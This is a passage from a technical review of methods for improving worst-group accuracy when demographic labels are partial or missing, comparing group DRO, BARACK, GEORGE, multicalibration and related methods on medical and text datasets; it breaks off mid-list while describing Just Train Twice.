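This table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for the three medical datasets, with standard deviations over three training runs. The column headings name the known attribute.

| Method | CheXpert, race | CheXpert, sex | MIMIC-IV, race | MIMIC-IV, sex | GRACE, age | GRACE, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.7 ± 3.4 | 41.7 ± 3.4 | 72.1 ± 0.3 | 72.1 ± 0.3 | 91.1 ± 1.1 | 93.3 ± 0.7 |
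| CRT | 71.1 ± 6.9 | 71.2 ± 6.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Group DRO | 69.6 ± 7.6 | 70.0 ± 7.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Evidential Alignment | 75.8 ± 0.9 | 75.6 ± 0.8 | 77.2 ± 0.3 | 77.3 ± 0.2 | 91.7 ± 0.8 | 91.6 ± 0.6 |
| MARLA | 73.4 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 1.7 | 78.5 ± 1.9 | 79.1 ± 0.6 | 92.6 ± 3.7 | 95.0 ± 0.4 |

The results for CivilComments, with each identity known in turn, are:

| Method | Black | LGBTQ | Muslim |
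|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.0 ± 7.5 | 48.0 ± 7.5 | 48.0 ± 7.5 |
| CRT | 62.8 ± 3.5 | 63.1 ± 3.5 | 61.5 ± 2.5 |
| Group DRO | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 62.9 ± 4.0 | 63.3 ± 3.4 |
| Evidential Alignment | 62.1 ± 1.1 | 63.7 ± 2.7 | 59.4 ± 2.0 |
| MARLA | 66.1 ± 1.2 | 66.8 ± 1.9 | 65.2 ± 1.8 |

On CheXpert, group DRO with race known was 27.9 percentage points more accurate than ERM on the worst combination of race, sex and label. Its results varied considerably between runs, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. Average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 80.9%, or about 77 more mistakes per 1,000 X-rays.

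CRT, which used no race labels in training, scored 1.5 points higher than group DRO. With standard deviations of about 7 points and only three runs each, the two are indistinguishable.

Most of these methods performed almost the same whether race or sex was the known attribute. One exception is GSR, which learns from group-labelled validation examples. It reached 74.0 ± 0.5% with race known but only 66.1 ± 0.4% with sex known.

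Group DRO may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers tried only one configuration of it in these experiments, compared with 25 for several other methods. Its success with large networks depends heavily on regularization, so a tuned version might have scored higher than 69.6%, although they did use early stopping.

Accuracy on the smallest groups is also uncertain because they have few test images. In the version of CheXpert that Yang and colleagues prepared for their 2023 benchmark, the smallest of the twelve groups makes up 0.3% of the training images. If the proportions are the same in the test set, about 100 of its 33,419 images come from that group. An accuracy of 70% on 100 images has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The standard deviations in the tables don't include this sampling error, because they measure differences between training runs that share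 one test set.

### One score for known and unknown groups

Gourabathina and colleagues report a single worst-group accuracy over all the test groups. They do not give separate figures for the known groups or name the worst combination, so it is hard to tell how much the hidden attribute mattered.

The worst-group accuracy of 69.6% in the race-only experiment does not show how much harm the missing sex labels did. Suppose the worst group was healthy Black women. If healthy Black men had about the same accuracy, the missing labels did little harm, and the classifier was poor on healthy Black patients of both sexes. If healthy Black men were at 90%, training on race had left a large gap between the sexes that the developers could not see.

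Each known group's accuracy is an average over its men and women, so no known group can have had a mean accuracy below 69.6% over the three runs. Conclusions about sex would require the accuracy for men and women within each known group, under both ERM and group DRO.

The problem is worse in CivilComments, where two of the sixteen test groups consist of comments that mention the known identity. If one of those two does worst, the score shows only that the other fourteen did no worse.

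### On CheXpert, balancing the labels is enough

The measures of imbalance in Yang and colleagues' benchmark imply that about 90% of the CheXpert images have one label and 10% have the other. The rare label is "no finding", because most of the X-rays show some abnormality. Training with ERM therefore strongly favors predicting illness, and its 41.7% on the worst group probably reflects false alarms among healthy patients of one race and sex. Studies of underdiagnosis measure a different error, missed illnesses.

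Grouping by race and label also corrects this imbalance, so measuring what race contributes requires a comparison that groups by label alone. The 2023 benchmark includes one. When Yang and colleagues withheld all demographic labels, they ran group DRO with just two groups, healthy and ill, and tested it on the same twelve groups of race, sex and label. The next table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, from their results and those of Gourabathina and colleagues.

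| Known during development | Group DRO | CRT |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 74.7 ± 0.3 | 74.6 ± 0.4 |
| Race and label | 69.6 ± 7.6 | 71.1 ± 6.9 |
| Sex and label | 70.0 ± 7.5 | 71.2 ± 6.9 |
| Race, sex and label | 74.5 ± 0.2 | 74.0 ± 0.2 |

Group DRO did as well with two groups as with all twelve. Complete records of race and sex therefore gave no measurable benefit on this dataset, and neither attribute could have added much on its own. The best result with one known attribute was 75.8%, from Evidential Alignment. Yang and colleagues also reached 75.8% without demographic records, by retraining a network's last layer on data balanced by label.

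The lower scores in the two middle rows are weak evidence that partial knowledge is worse than none, because CRT never uses race or sex in training, yet its score dips by about as much as group DRO's. Gourabathina and colleagues ran the partial-knowledge experiments separately from the others, and the much larger standard deviations suggest that something else about those runs differed. Model selection may also contribute, since CRT used the known attribute in that step.

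X-rays from a second hospital, in Boston, support the explanation based on rare labels. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, this dataset, MIMIC-CXR, has the same prediction task and the same twelve groups as CheXpert, but its labels split about 60 to 40. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 68.6%, against 41.7% on CheXpert, and none of the other methods they compared without demographic labels scored above 68.7%. With more balanced labels, most of ERM's disadvantage disappeared, and so did the benefit of correcting it. The two hospitals differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

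CheXpert is also a poor test of the benefits of demographic labels because race and sex barely predict the diagnosis in it, so a classifier gains little from using them as shortcuts. Yang and colleagues measured the association between class label and attribute with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and found 0.03 for CheXpert, 0.31 for CelebA and 0.87 for Waterbirds.

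Attribute labels help much more when the attribute is strongly associated with the class. On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 68.3% with groups based only on hair colour and 88.9% when the groups also included sex. On Waterbirds, it was 73.1% with groups based only on the kind of bird and 91.4% when they also included the background. The figures in each pair come from different implementations, which may explain part of each difference but are unlikely to explain all of a gap of about 20 points. The CheXpert result therefore applies to one common situation, in which a rare label causes most of the errors, and does not show that demographic records are useless in general.

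As an easy first check, the X-ray developers can train a second model with groups based on the label alone before crediting an improvement to their race data. If the second model does as well on the race groups they can measure, the race data probably contributed little. They still cannot check the result for women, whose records are missing.

### Groups that ignore the label

High accuracy is easy to reach on GRACE because only 173 of the 4,482 test patients died. ERM has an average accuracy of 95.1% and scores above 90% on every combination of age and sex. A classifier that predicted survival for everyone would average 96.1%, close to the best score of any method. It would also do well on every combination, because most patients in each group survived.

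ERM comes close to being that classifier. In further results for models developed without group knowledge, Gourabathina and colleagues divide the groups by label as well. ERM identified only 2.3% of the patients who died. The table compares it with class-balanced resampling, which draws patients who died and patients who survived equally often:

| Training | Deaths identified | Worst of four groups (age and sex) | Worst group when also divided by label |
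|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.3% |
| Class-balanced resampling | 68.9% | 71.8% | 62.4% |

The two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. With groups of age and sex, ERM appears about 21 points better, although it misses nearly every death. The partial-knowledge experiments on GRACE use these same undivided groups, and class-balanced resampling with age known scored 35.4%, the lowest of any method. From the score alone, it is unclear whether this is a real failure or partly reflects false alarms from a classifier that catches many more deaths.

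MIMIC-IV has a milder form of the problem. About 20% of the test patients returned within 30 days, so predicting "no return" for everyone gives 80.0% average accuracy, the same as ERM. Such a classifier would also match ERM's worst-group accuracy of 72.1% on a group in which 27.9% returned. MARLA and Evidential Alignment did better on the worst group without losing average accuracy, so their predictions differ from ERM's, but it is unclear whether they identified more of the patients who returned.

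The extra results for MIMIC-IV do not settle this. In them, ERM's accuracy is 60.6% on patients who returned and 58.9% on those who did not. Average accuracy must lie between those two figures, so they cannot come from the same classifier, at the same decision threshold, as the 80.0% average. The label matters here as well, since dividing the groups defined by race and sex by label lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 36.2%.

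Gourabathina and colleagues give no partial-knowledge results for group DRO on either dataset. With complete knowledge of the groups, group DRO scored 76.2 ± 0.5% on MIMIC-IV, 4.1 points above ERM and about the same as CRT's 76.0 ± 0.4%. On GRACE it scored 90.8 ± 1.8%, below ERM's 93.3 ± 0.7%. Since ERM's high score on GRACE comes from predicting survival for nearly everyone, a lower score is not necessarily worse.

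### Other identities in CivilComments

The CivilComments experiment tests whether training on one identity helps with other identities, not whether it helps with combinations. A comment about Black women counts towards both the "Black" and the "female" groups. *WILDS* defines the groups this way, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes the resulting overlap. None of the sixteen groups is specific to comments that mention both identities. A classifier could therefore do badly on comments about Black women and still score well on all sixteen, as long as those comments are a small enough part of the groups they belong to.

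The known identity also gives group DRO very little information about the others. In the *WILDS* test data, 4,872 of the 133,782 comments (3.6%) mention Black people. If the training data are similar, more than 96% of comments fall into the two groups that do not mention Black people. These groups contain the other comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people, along with a much larger number about other subjects. Group DRO can change the balance between toxic and non-toxic comments in these two groups, but it cannot single out the comments that mention Muslims.

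Even so, group DRO beat ERM by 15 to 19 points, depending on the known identity. Much of this gain again comes from balancing the labels, since CRT beat ERM by 13 to 15 points. Group DRO beat CRT by 3.9 points with Black known and 1.8 with Muslim known, but trailed it by 0.2 with LGBTQ known. The 3.9-point gain may be a real benefit of the identity labels, but three runs are too few to be sure. They are also too few to be sure that group DRO does better with Black known (66.7%) than with LGBTQ known (62.9%).

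### Why the cost of partial knowledge is hard to measure

Gourabathina and colleagues also report results with complete knowledge of the attributes, and they conclude that methods such as group DRO can degrade substantially with only partial knowledge. Their tables do not support a reliable estimate of how much accuracy developers lose by having one attribute instead of all of them.

The complete-knowledge table lists group DRO at 77.7% on CivilComments, but this appears to be its MultiNLI score, since Sagawa and colleagues reported the same number for MultiNLI. The two entries look swapped, which would make the CivilComments score 69.9%. With one known identity, group DRO scores 3 to 7 points lower than that.

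This comparison is weak evidence, as the results for ERM show. ERM uses no group labels in training, so partial knowledge should hardly affect it, but its worst-group accuracy was 48.0% in the partial-knowledge experiment and 63.2% in the other two settings. The test data may also differ. The 63.2% figure matches a result from the 2023 benchmark of Yang and colleagues, whose version of CivilComments has 71,854 test comments, while the full *WILDS* test set has 133,782.

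On CheXpert, ERM has the same score in every setting, but other methods' scores change in opposite directions. LISA, which blends pairs of training examples chosen by group and label, scored 39.5% with race known and 75.6% with complete knowledge. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every group, scored 71.4% with race known and 34.4% with complete knowledge. Adding sex labels is unlikely to have halved its accuracy, so other differences between the experiments must have large effects. Those differences could also explain the gap in LISA's scores.

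Comparisons between methods within one partial-knowledge experiment are safer, because those methods share a test and a known attribute. They show which method performs best when an attribute is missing, but not how much the missing attribute lowers performance. To measure that, researchers would need to run the same implementation of group DRO, with the same amount of tuning, on groups based on the label alone, on race and label, and on race, label and the missing attribute.

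### Other tests of the same design

Few other experiments hide an attribute or a combination during training and then test on it. The UrbanCars study by Li and colleagues did this with image backgrounds and objects, and found that performance on some combinations got worse. The closest test involving identities is in an appendix to *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), which proposes a robust training method that protects only groups with simple descriptions.

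This test used CivilComments, but with real combinations. Group DRO knew all eight identities separately and trained on the usual sixteen groups. The test added every pair of identities, such as toxic comments that mention both women and Black people. Eight identities form 28 pairs, and each pair appears with two labels, so there were 16 + 2 × 28 = 72 test groups. The table gives the lowest accuracy over all 72 in per cent, with standard errors over five runs:

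| Method | Worst of 72 groups |
|---|---|
| ERM | 52.8 ± 0.8 |
| Reweighting by label | 61.9 ± 0.8 |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO | 62.9 ± 0.8 |
| Group DRO, single identities | 63.0 ± 0.8 |

Training on single identities raised the worst group's score by about 10 points, even when the test groups included pairs of identities. This is the best evidence so far that the benefit can carry over to real intersections. But reweighting by label alone gave about nine tenths of that gain, and its score is statistically indistinguishable from group DRO's. Two research teams have now found much the same pattern on CivilComments with different test groups.

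In the 2023 experiment, every method's lowest group accuracy was also lower across 72 groups than across the original sixteen. This is less informative than it sounds, because adding groups to the list can never raise a classifier's lowest group accuracy. Pairs of identities are also rarer than single ones, so their measured accuracies are noisier, and the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be below the true minimum.

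If a model trained with labels for single identities performs poorly on combinations, one remedy is to train on the combinations. *WILDS* reports a group DRO model trained with 512 groups, one for each pairing of a label with a possible set of the eight identities. It performed similarly to the other group DRO models. However, the benchmark measures performance on groups based on single identities, so the comparison does not show whether the extra groups helped with comments that mention two or three identities.

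Recent studies with related designs address somewhat different questions. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, audited networks that classify faces as male or female. They grouped the faces by combinations of race, age and conditions such as lighting, image quality and glasses or other accessories. Accuracy for the worst group was as much as 26.4 points below overall accuracy. They then tried group DRO and several other remedies with complete labels for the combined groups, but none worked consistently across three datasets and two kinds of network. The audit excludes groups below a minimum size, which makes its estimates more stable but omits the rarest combinations.

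*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* varies the test groups instead of the training groups. It evaluates its models on several sets of groups, each defined by a different combination of sensitive attributes, and finds that its method's worst-group performance generally stays strong. This is a useful check that a result does not depend on one choice of test groups, but it does not isolate the effect of knowing one attribute and lacking another.

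Some studies with several attributes never test combinations of them. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) forms groups from the label and one attribute at a time, finds the worst group's score for each attribute, and averages these scores. If we ignore the label, accuracy in the invented X-ray table from the beginning is 83.2% for the worse-served race and 90.0% for the worse-served sex. The average is 86.6%, but accuracy for Black women is 70%.

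Yang and colleagues point out the same gap in their 2023 benchmark. They treated each combination of race and sex as one value of a single attribute. They left to future research the case of several attributes, where correcting for one may make results for another worse.

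## Methods that infer missing group labels or guard against many groupings

Developers who lack group labels can try to infer them, or they can prepare a classifier for many possible groupings. The methods differ mainly in what information they need. BARACK and Worst-off DRO need true group labels for some people in the data. GEORGE needs none, because it looks for groups in a trained network's features. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration can also work without demographic labels, but only for groups identifiable from the classifier's inputs.

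### Predicting the missing labels

*BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) proposes a two-stage method. Developers first train a group classifier on the examples with recorded groups and use it to predict the groups of the rest. They then run group DRO on the whole dataset, using true groups where they have them and predicted groups elsewhere.

The group classifier also receives the correct class label as an input. Most groups combine an attribute with the label, so the classifier only has to predict the attribute. Without this input, the final model's worst-group accuracy fell on every dataset, often by 10 points or more.

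The main tests used 32 labelled examples per group for training and the same number for validation. Two of the datasets, one of handwritten digits with few 8s and one of animal and vehicle photographs with few aeroplanes, were new to this report. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Its third column shows the best result from three methods that train without group labels, though two of them use group labels to choose a model.

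| Dataset | ERM | Best without training group labels | BARACK | Group DRO, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.6 | 88.0 | 89.6 | 90.9 |
| CelebA | 39.7 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| Digits | 93.4 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 98.6 |
| Animals and vehicles | 88.4 | 93.4 | 94.5 | 97.0 |

BARACK did far better than ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA, but only slightly better than the methods in the third column. On the digits, it did no better than those methods.

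On CelebA, 32 examples per group is 128 of the 162,770 training images. But developers would have to check about 560 blond faces to find 32 men, because men are only 5.7% of the blond people in the data.

The guarantee depends on the group classifier's mistakes. If its error rate is at most r on every group, the rarest group has share q of the population, and there are n training examples, then with high probability:

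worst-group loss ≤ lowest possible worst-group loss + a term of order (r/q + 1/√(qn))

The division by q reflects how easily people from other groups can be mistaken for members of a rare group and make up much of its predicted membership. Suppose the group classifier mislabels 5% of every group and assigns everyone it mislabels from the other groups to the rare one. If the rare group is 8% of the population, like the Black women in the X-ray table, 38% of its predicted members belong to other groups. That share rises to 84% if the rare group is 1% of the population.

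When Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues replaced r with a standard estimate based on the number of labelled examples, this guarantee was slightly worse than their guarantee for group DRO on the labelled examples alone. In the experiments, however, BARACK always beat that simpler approach, even when the predicted groups were quite inaccurate. On the animals and vehicles, the group classifier recognized only 67.9% of its worst group, but the final model's worst-group accuracy was 94.5%.

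A likely explanation is that the group classifier's mistakes were close to random. The researchers randomly flipped some of the true group labels to match the classifier's error rates and ran group DRO again, and the results were similar in most settings. Random mistakes mix other people into a group but don't selectively remove its hardest cases. It would be much worse if a group classifier for X-rays mislabeled as men specifically the Black women whose illnesses are hardest to see, because results for the predicted group "Black women" would then look better than results for the real group.

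In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, Ghosal and Li (2023) use the group classifier's probabilities instead of assigning each example to a single group. If the classifier gives a patient a 70% probability of being a woman, 70% of that patient's loss counts towards the women's group and 30% towards the men's. With group labels for 988 CelebA validation images, this method reached 89.4% worst-group accuracy. Ordinary group DRO reached 88.7 ± 1.5% with group labels for all 182,637 training and validation images, so the two results are indistinguishable.

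Neither study tested intersections of demographic attributes. For CivilComments, Ghosal and Li merged all eight identities into one attribute indicating whether a comment mentions any of them.

### Preparing for the worst assignment

Predicting people's race or sex raises privacy problems, especially when they have chosen not to disclose it. Lokhande and colleagues avoid this with Worst-off DRO, which considers every way of assigning the unlabelled people to groups that is consistent with the known labels and with each group's approximate size. The objective is:

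minimize over h: the maximum, over all allowed assignments and all groups, of the loss of classifier h on the group

The true assignment is one of those allowed, so the maximum is an upper bound on the true worst-group loss on the training data. Group DRO on predicted labels has no such guarantee, because the predicted groups may have a lower worst-group loss than the real ones.

The bound is useful only if the set of allowed assignments is small, which is why the group sizes matter. Developers may know these sizes from another source or estimate them from the people with labels. Estimating them this way requires the labels to be "missing completely at random", meaning whether a label is missing has nothing to do with the person. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of the men state their sex and only 40% of the women do. Women then make up a third of the labelled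 patients, so developers using that estimate would rule out an assignment with the correct 50% of women unless they allowed an error of at least 17 percentage points.

Even with random gaps, rare groups are a problem. For N examples, K of them labelled, the allowed set contains the true assignment with a probability of at least:

1 − 2exp(−2Nε²) − 2exp(−2Kδ²)

Here ε + δ is the error allowed in each group's share. In the Waterbirds experiment, N was 4,795 and K was 508. Allowing an error of 7 percentage points (ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05) gives a probability of at least 80%, but the rarest group is only 1.2% of the data. The formula is conservative. The typical sampling error for a group this rare is about half a percentage point, but that is still a large fraction of 1.2%.

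With group labels on about 10% of examples, Worst-off DRO raised minority-group accuracy above ERM's by 26 points on CMNIST (coloured digits), 5 on Waterbirds, 4 on CelebA and 3 on Adult. Except on CMNIST, these gains were less than a quarter of those from group DRO with complete labels. On Waterbirds, a method that uses no group labels in training did just as well as Worst-off DRO. Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues suggest that the upper bound Worst-off DRO minimises may be too loose to be a good training objective. The CelebA results are consistent with this, since Worst-off DRO reached 49% with 8,030 labelled images and BARACK reached 83.8% with 128 for training, although the two studies trained their models differently.

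### When nobody's sex is on record

Both methods are for data in which some examples lack group labels, but the X-ray developers have no sex labels at all. BARACK's first stage would therefore have no examples labeled as men or women to learn from.

Worst-off DRO could still run if the developers knew what share of patients are women, but it would learn almost nothing about sex. Lokhande and colleagues show that when group sizes are known but no one has a group label, the worst assignment puts the people with the highest losses into small groups with high weights. The classifier in the X-ray table makes 776 mistakes, and Black women are 800 of its 10,000 patients. With neither race nor sex on record, the worst assignment would label all 776 misdiagnosed patients as Black women, for an error rate of 97% in that group. This is close to the artificial group of mistakes that Jain and colleagues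 warned about.

If every assignment must also match the recorded races, the highest possible error rate for Black women falls to 42%, which equals the mixture bound. Lowering this limit requires making fewer mistakes on Black patients, which group DRO on race also does.

Developers need another source of information about patients' sex. They could ask a random sample of patients, so that sex would be missing for only some patients instead of all of them. They could also train a classifier to predict sex using X-rays from another hospital that records it, which is plausible because X-ray models encode sex well. But BARACK's guarantee would then depend on that classifier's error rate at their own hospital, which they could not measure without knowing the sex of some patients there.

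### Clusters as substitutes for groups

GEORGE, introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), needs no group labels. Developers first train an ordinary classifier and take its features from just before the output layer. Within each class, they reduce these features to a few dimensions and cluster the examples. They choose the number of clusters automatically, using a score for how well the clusters separate, and take an extra step to pick up small ones. Finally, they use group DRO to train a new classifier with the clusters as its groups.

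It makes sense to look for subgroups in the features because the classifier's verdict depends only on them. If two subgroups of ill patients have the same distribution of features, the classifier must detect the same share of illnesses in both, so a large accuracy gap means that their features differ. If each subgroup's features also follow a normal distribution, a version of GEORGE provably approaches the lowest worst-group loss at the same rate as group DRO with true group labels, as the data grow.

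These are the worst-group accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 | 76.2 | 90.7 |
| Digits | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.8 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 52.4 | 85.9 |

CelebA is the closest of these datasets to the X-ray problem because its hidden attribute is sex. GEORGE gained only 11 of a possible 45 points on it. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 90% of them, but 87% of its images were of blond women. Giving that cluster extra weight therefore mostly adds weight to blond women, whom the classifier already serves well.

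Accuracy measured on clusters can also overstate a classifier's accuracy on demographic groups. GEORGE's accuracy on its worst CelebA cluster was 71.8%, almost 20 points above its accuracy on blond men, which developers could not measure without records of sex.

Clustering follows whatever varies most in the features, which may not be demographic. On images of skin lesions, GEORGE separated benign lesions with a brightly coloured patch in the image from those without one. In 60% of runs, it also split the benign images without a patch into two clusters. In one cluster, 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with less than 7% in the other. These groups are medically useful and nobody had specified them, but they are not divided by sex. On chest X-rays, the clusters might just as easily reflect chest drains or the type of scanner as demographics.

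A network can encode sex without forming a cluster for each sex. The linear classifier that Yang and colleagues used to detect sex needed patients of known sex to find the right direction in the features, and clustering doesn't use such labels. Intersections are even harder to find by clustering, because they are smaller and may differ from neighbouring groups in several directions at once.

The choice of features to cluster strongly affects accuracy. When Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues clustered features from a large pretrained image model, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86.0%, the same as with true group labels. The share of blond men in the matching cluster rose only from 13% to 15%, so better matching alone may not explain the increase. On Waterbirds, the pretrained features did worse than the original ones. Without any group labels, developers have no reliable way to tell which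 features to use.

### Accurate predictions for every identifiable group

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration require accurate predicted probabilities for every group in a large collection of possibly overlapping groups, instead of trying to find the one correct grouping. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced both ideas, although the name "multiaccuracy" came later.

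Write f(x) for the predicted probability that patient x is ill, and let y be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. In the form that Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, use, a classifier is multiaccurate if, for every group S in the collection:

|average over all patients of (y − f(x)) × [1 if x is in S, otherwise 0]| ≤ α

The predictions for each group must be right on average. The condition is looser for small groups because it averages the error over all patients, not just those in the group. With α = 0.01, the average prediction for a group with 8% of the patients can be off by up to 0.01/0.08, or 12.5 percentage points.

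Multicalibration is stricter. Among the members of S who receive any particular prediction, such as 30%, about that share must really be ill.

Suppose there are equal numbers of Black men and Black women, 30% of the men and 70% of the women are ill, and the classifier gives every Black patient a 50% chance of illness. The predictions are calibrated for Black patients as a whole, but they are 20 points too low for the women. If the collection includes Black women, the classifier fails both tests and has to change.

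Neither condition guarantees a low error rate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of ten-day forecasts for two cities. In one, the forecast is an 80% chance of rain every day, and it rains on eight days; in the other, the forecast is 20% every day, and it rains on two. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but with a 50% cut-off for predicting rain, the forecast for the drier city misses both rainy days. Similarly, a multicalibrated X-ray classifier could miss most illnesses in a group where illness is rare.

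### How far the inputs identify a group

A collection can consist of every group that a simple rule, such as a small decision tree or a combination of four features, picks out from the inputs. The developers then don't need sex labels if one of these rules can identify women from the X-ray itself, though the guarantee for women depends on how accurately the rule identifies them.

If a rule disagrees with the true group for a share d of all patients, the bias on the true group, measured over all patients as above, can be as high as α + d. Suppose α is 0.005 and a rule for recognizing Black women misclassifies 2% of all patients. Black women are 8% of patients, so their average prediction could be off by as much as (0.005 + 0.02)/0.08, or about 31 percentage points. With a perfect rule, the limit would be about 6 points. These are worst cases, but they show that a small misidentification rate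 can matter a lot for a small group. If no rule distinguishes Black women from Black men, neither group has a separate guarantee.

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, also prove a bound on error rates. For a group with at least share γ of the population:

error rate of the group ≤ 2(α + τ)/γ

Here τ measures how closely some function in the collection matches a target that is +1 for healthy members of the group, −1 for ill members and 0 for everyone else, so the function has to predict the diagnosis as well as group membership. For Black women in the X-ray table, α + τ would have to be below 0.012 to guarantee an error rate under the current 30%.

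### Correcting a classifier step by step

Kim and colleagues turned multiaccuracy into a practical procedure called Multiaccuracy Boost. It works on a finished classifier, so developers need only its predictions and a modest set of patients with known diagnoses:

1. Calculate the classifier's error, f(x) − y, for each patient.
2. Train a simple model, such as a linear regression or a decision tree, to predict these errors from the inputs. Do this for all patients together, and separately for those whom the original classifier called ill and those whom it called healthy.
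3. Take the model that best matches the errors. If the match is no stronger than α, stop.
4. Otherwise, lower the predictions where the model finds them too high and raise them where it finds them too low. Repeat with fresh data.

If the simple model can predict the errors, its predictions identify a group of patients for whom the classifier is biased, even if no one has named that group. The researchers also prove a "do no harm" property: if the original classifier had a low error rate on a group that the simple model can identify, the correction cannot raise that rate much.

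The procedure for multicalibration is similar, but it checks each group separately at each level of predicted risk. Any loss of accuracy is small. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that developers can make any predictor multicalibrated while adding less than 6α to its average squared error.

Kim and colleagues tested their procedure on recognizing gender in photographs, predicting income, and a partly artificial medical diagnosis task. The correction improved accuracy for minority groups, including Black women, even though it did not have access to the minority attributes. This is direct evidence that the approach can help an unlabelled intersection when the inputs contain information about it. On the photographs, the search for errors worked better with features from a separate network, trained without labels, than with the classifier's own features, possibly because the classifier's features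 had lost information that would reveal its mistakes.

Multiaccuracy also limits the damage from bad records. If half of a population is ill and a model must call everyone ill or everyone healthy, changing a few diagnoses in one group can flip ERM's prediction for every group. Hu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable multiaccurate algorithm, a group's average prediction can change only about as much as that group's own data did. For the X-ray developers, careless labelling of one group's images would then have little effect on the average predictions for the others.

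### The cost in data

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave an algorithm that can protect many more groups with little extra data. The amount of data it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so squaring the number of groups only doubles the data needed. However, that amount rises steeply as the allowed error shrinks.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) established that multicalibration needs on the order of 1/ε³ examples to reach an error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. No algorithm can do better in the hardest cases, even one that randomizes its predictions.

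The error here is again an average over the whole population, so small groups require a smaller ε and therefore more data. To keep the calibration error within Black women to 5 points when they are 8% of patients, ε must be 0.004. Then 1/ε² is 62,500 and 1/ε³ is about 15.6 million. The formulas leave out constants, so these are not exact numbers of patients, but their ratio of 250 shows how large the difference can be.

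The steeper rate applies when the collection of groups grows as the target error shrinks. For a short, fixed list of groups, developers can estimate the risk for each combination separately, and the rate returns to 1/ε². However, as with auditing, the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added.

### Whether the extra step helps

The largest test so far suggests that multicalibration often adds little to ordinary methods. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tables, images and text. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, some of them intersections such as Black women, and measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group.

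On tabular data, simple neural networks were usually well calibrated for every group without correction. On one medical dataset, the worst group's calibration error was 0.086 with ordinary training and 0.076 after the better of two multicalibration algorithms, a difference well within the variation between runs. A mortgage dataset was an exception, where the error fell by 0.03 to 0.07. Correction also requires data that the classifier has not trained on, and on the mortgage dataset, setting aside enough for the best calibration lowered accuracy by about 2%.

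Larger image and text models benefited more. The original multicalibration algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02. But isotonic regression, a much simpler correction, sometimes did as well or better. It adjusts all predictions with a single rising curve and uses no groups. Here are the worst group's calibration errors in two of the experiments:

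| Task | ERM | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On the product reviews, multicalibration clearly did better, although accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%.

The success of isotonic regression on the toxic comments suggests that most of the worst group's error there came from a problem that all groups shared. Isotonic regression adjusts everyone's predictions with the same curve, so it can't fix a bias against one group alone. If a Black woman and a white man both receive a 30% prediction, their adjusted predictions will also be equal. Developers can try isotonic regression first because it is quick and needs no tuning, but it can't replace multicalibration when the bias is specific to an intersection.

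Later studies have looked for settings where the extra step matters more. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) added faces and skin lesions to its tests because of the weak results on tabular data. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) found that correction can help even without clean outcome labels, especially for classifiers that start out badly calibrated. That would help a hospital with few confirmed diagnoses, but it doesn't address missing demographic records.

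## Methods that learn from the model's own errors

Several methods use a network's mistakes to look for unlabelled groups, rather than clustering its features. They assume that the examples a first model gets wrong tend to come from subgroups on which it performs poorly. Giving those examples more weight should therefore help these subgroups, even if nobody knows who belongs to them.

The invented X-ray table fits this premise fairly well. Black women are 8% of the patients but account for 240 of the 776 mistakes, or 31%. White women account for another 240, because there are five times as many of them. Extra weight on mistakes gives Black women more influence on training, but other groups' mistakes get the extra weight too.

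### CVaR-DRO, Just Train Twice and AFR

CVaR-DRO, named after conditional value at risk, minimizes the average loss on the fraction α of training examples with the highest losses. Any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data has an average loss no higher than this value, so a low value means a low average loss for every such group, whether or not group membership is recorded.

With 0-1 loss, however, CVaR-DRO would pick the same classifier as ordinary training (ERM). If the error rate R is below α, the worst-off fraction α of examples contains every mistake plus some correctly classified examples, so its error rate is R/α. Minimizing R/α also minimizes R. The two methods can differ in practice because networks train on losses that also depend on how confident each prediction is.

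Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler procedure, known as JTT:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, but stop early.
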